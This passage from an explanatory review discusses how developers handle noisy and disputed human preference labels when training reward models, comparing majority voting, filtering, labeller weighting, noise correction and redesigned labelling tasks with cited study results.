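Three single labels on different pairs may still be more useful than one majority label, because a reward model applies what it learns from one pair to others. A label contributes roughly (2q − 1)², where q is the chance that it favours the better answer. By this measure, one majority label contributes 0.57, and three single labels contribute 3 × 0.31 = 0.94. Majority voting also discards information, since a 2–1 vote and a 3–0 vote produce the same label.

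*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) similarly found, through theory and experiments, that when labels are expensive and new items are cheap, labelling many items once is better than labelling a few items repeatedly, as long as the workers are good enough. Repeated labels become more useful as workers become less accurate. *ActiveLab* (2023) simulated labellers on data about a robot's movements and found that being able to relabel old items improved accuracy more when the labellers made more mistakes. Repeated labels also make sense for golden questions and test sets, where each answer has to be right.

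A developer can get the same majority as with three labels per pair by buying the third only when the first two disagree. If labels are 78% accurate, each pair then needs 2.34 labels on average, a saving of 22%. *Minority Reports* (2025) describes a more elaborate rule for skipping labels that are unlikely to change the result. On records of past crowd work, the rule cut costs by 35% and preserved more than 99.9% of the majority labels.

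A preserved majority can still be wrong. In the invented-law example, 58% of single labels favour the friendly letter, and a majority of three labels would favour it 62% of the time.

Buying more pairs also has limits. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a smaller starting set barely improved its reward models. After people and AI models checked and filtered the data, 290,000 pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. The unchecked pairs may have been unhelpful for reasons other than wrong labels.

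### Dropping close and disputed pairs

Many developers discard the pairs on which labellers hesitate or disagree. For Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five people to rate each pair from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second answer much better). They kept the three most similar ratings, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those were more than two points apart, and then excluded the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.84 after the first two steps and to 0.88 after the last. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same procedure for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which has more than 40,000 pairs.

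Removing labels that disagree automatically raises agreement, so these figures don't show that the remaining labels are accurate. If five people rate a pair −3, −2, 1, 2 and 3, the procedure keeps 1, 2 and 3 and records that the second answer is better, although two of the five strongly preferred the first.

Filtering by agreement also exaggerates preferences. If each pair has three independent labels, keeping only the unanimous pairs cubes the odds in favour of the more popular kind of answer, which triples the learned gap. In the landlord example, the 78/22 split becomes 98/2 and the gap grows from 1.27 to 3.80, well above the correct 2.20. The 70% agreement filter in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has this effect.

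By the same arithmetic, if 30% of people really do prefer friendly letters, their preference makes up only 7% of the unanimous labels. Such disagreement is common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 10,000 pairs with four labels each and found that people disagreed about which answer was better on about 39% of them, not counting pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Discarding disputed pairs would therefore remove much of the evidence about what different people want.

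Experiments on whether filtering helps have had mixed results:

- *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found that reward models learned faster and generalised better from pairs with a robust preference than from ambiguous ones.
- Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained simulated bodies to stand, walk and run from human preferences. Using only the examples with high agreement did not meaningfully improve performance.
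- Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found that close pairs harmed a language model trained on preferences directly, but helped if the model just learned to imitate the preferred answer in each.

Pang and colleagues therefore trained on the clear comparisons first, then used the close pairs for imitation. This worked better than the usual training on all the comparisons. However, AI models had rated the answers, so a close pair was one with similar ratings, not one on which people hesitated. The method also doesn't carry over to a separate reward model, which only scores answers and so can't imitate them.

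Developers can instead keep the "slightly better" labels and give them less weight. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues multiplied the training penalty by one for "slightly better", two for "better" and three for "much better". Their reward model scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 91.5 when all labels counted equally. The gain is small, and their later paper, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, argues that flaws in RewardBench make it an unfair test.

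Another approach keeps disputed pairs but requires a smaller gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked three people to estimate how many out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. An ordinary reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates when the question had one correct answer, but only 0.57 when it had several. The researchers then had a language model vote ten times on each training pair, and required a larger score gap when the vote was more lopsided. This raised the correlation to 0.63 for questions with several correct answers and hardly changed it for the others. But a language model's votes may misrepresent minorities, and the people in the test only guessed what others would prefer.

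Some labels are plain mistakes that a developer can safely correct. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels in Anthropic's dataset with the choices of eight highly rated reward models. On 7% of pairs, none of the eight matched the human label, and on another 19% only one to three did. Three people then judged a sample again. Among the pairs where no reward model had matched the original label and most of the three people also rejected it, 64% of the labels were clear mistakes, so clear mistakes in this group make up at most about 4.5% of the dataset. Most of the other labels that conflicted with the reward models' choices were on pairs where the better answer was less obvious, so replacing every conflicting label with the reward models' choice would also overwrite legitimate preferences.

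### Weighting labellers and allowing for mistakes

A developer can give some labellers more influence than others instead of filtering pairs. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without knowing the right labels in advance. The method starts with an estimate of the right label for each pair and calculates how often each labeller matches it. It then estimates the right labels again, relying more on labellers who matched more often, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

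The method also gives pairs more weight when reliable labellers agree. It scores agreement from 0 to 1. Among five equally reliable people, a 3–2 split scores 0.03 and a 5–0 vote scores 1. The training weight computed from this score never falls below one half, so disputed pairs still count. Huang and colleagues report better results than with standard methods.

The method's weakness is the assumption that each pair has one true preference. Under that assumption, a "reliable" labeller is mostly one who agrees with other people, so the method has the same problems as paying labellers for agreement.

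Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labellers who make the same choice when asked again later, with different wording, or with the answers in a different order. This wouldn't penalise a firm minority view, but it would favour people who rely on fixed shortcuts, and the researchers haven't shown that filtering by consistency makes verdicts more accurate.

A third repair changes the training formula. If ε is the chance that a mistake reverses a label and p is the chance of choosing the first answer without mistakes, the probability of a label for the first answer is

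(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

An attention rate of 70% corresponds to ε = 0.15. With that value, the formula maps a 78/22 split back to a 90/10 preference, and the reward model learns the correct gap of 2.20. Surprising labels also have less influence. A label that the reward model predicted with 10% probability has only about 3.5 times the influence of one it predicted with 90%, compared with nine times without the correction.

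But the developer has to know ε to make this correction. If labellers read every pair and their real preferences are split 78/22, the correction wrongly turns a mild preference into a strong one. Repeat agreement can't distinguish the two cases, so the developer has to estimate ε with something like golden questions.

Mistakes are also more likely on some pairs than others. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate a separate ε for each pair from features such as length. These are their results for a small language model, measured as accuracy on clean test pairs:

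| Training method | No added swaps | 20% swapped | 40% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68% | 59% | 52% |
| Correction with one fixed ε | 70% | 62% | 48% |
| Separate ε for each pair | 73% | 70% | 71% |

The experiment's design favoured the new method, because the researchers made the swaps depend on features of the answers and then gave the method some of those features to look for. Real labellers might make mistakes for reasons the data doesn't record, such as being tired or not knowing any medicine.

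### Changing the task

Developers can also try to improve labels by changing what labellers see and do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a simple driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. A van loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People watched two short stretches of driving and said which they preferred.

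They could judge by the points the van collected, or by how close its decisions came to the best possible ones. The two rules can conflict, because a van may pick up a coin while driving away from its destination. A reward model has to assume that people follow some rule, and it learns the wrong scores if they follow another. The researchers tried to move people towards each rule in turn:

| Change | People per group | Shift towards judging by points | Shift towards judging by decisions |
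|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant number for each stretch | 39–43 | Clear | Clear |
| Training people to apply the rule | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Training on one game, then judging another | 10 | Clear | None |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

Showing people the number worked even though nobody told them to use it. Developers can rarely do this, because if they could calculate the right number for each answer, they wouldn't need labellers. They can show partial measures, such as a letter's word count or a program's test results, but these could also do harm. If labellers rely on whatever number is on the screen, a misleading one will bias them all in the same direction.

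Training was the most effective practical method, but it was demanding. People who learned to judge decisions in one game and then learned a second game reported more difficulty concentrating than people who had learned to judge by points. That may be why their training didn't carry over. They also had less room to change, since untrained people already judged largely by decisions.

The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game that involved chance, neither rewording produced a significant shift towards its intended rule. Rewording takes little effort, so even a small effect might be worthwhile, but a developer should test a new question before relying on it.

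In most of the experiments, reward models trained on the shifted preferences also produced better driving. One exception was the group trained to judge by points in the original game, whose labels followed the rule closely but led to worse driving than labels from untrained people. Labels that follow the assumed rule more closely therefore don't always produce a better reward model.

These results may not carry over to chatbot answers, because the players knew exactly how many points everything was worth, and a chatbot answer such as a letter to a landlord has no set point values. The two rules mostly coincide for a single answer, but the difference between them matters more for long tasks, such as judging a recording of an AI agent at work.

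A simpler change is for the labelling form to let people decline to choose. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option in *HelpSteer2-Preference* so that labellers would look harder for differences. Yeh and colleagues added the options "both are good" and "both are bad" when their three annotators relabelled Anthropic's pairs. The annotators called both answers bad in a significant share of the pairs about harmful requests. Forcing a choice on such a pair teaches the reward model that one bad answer is better than another, but not that both are bad.
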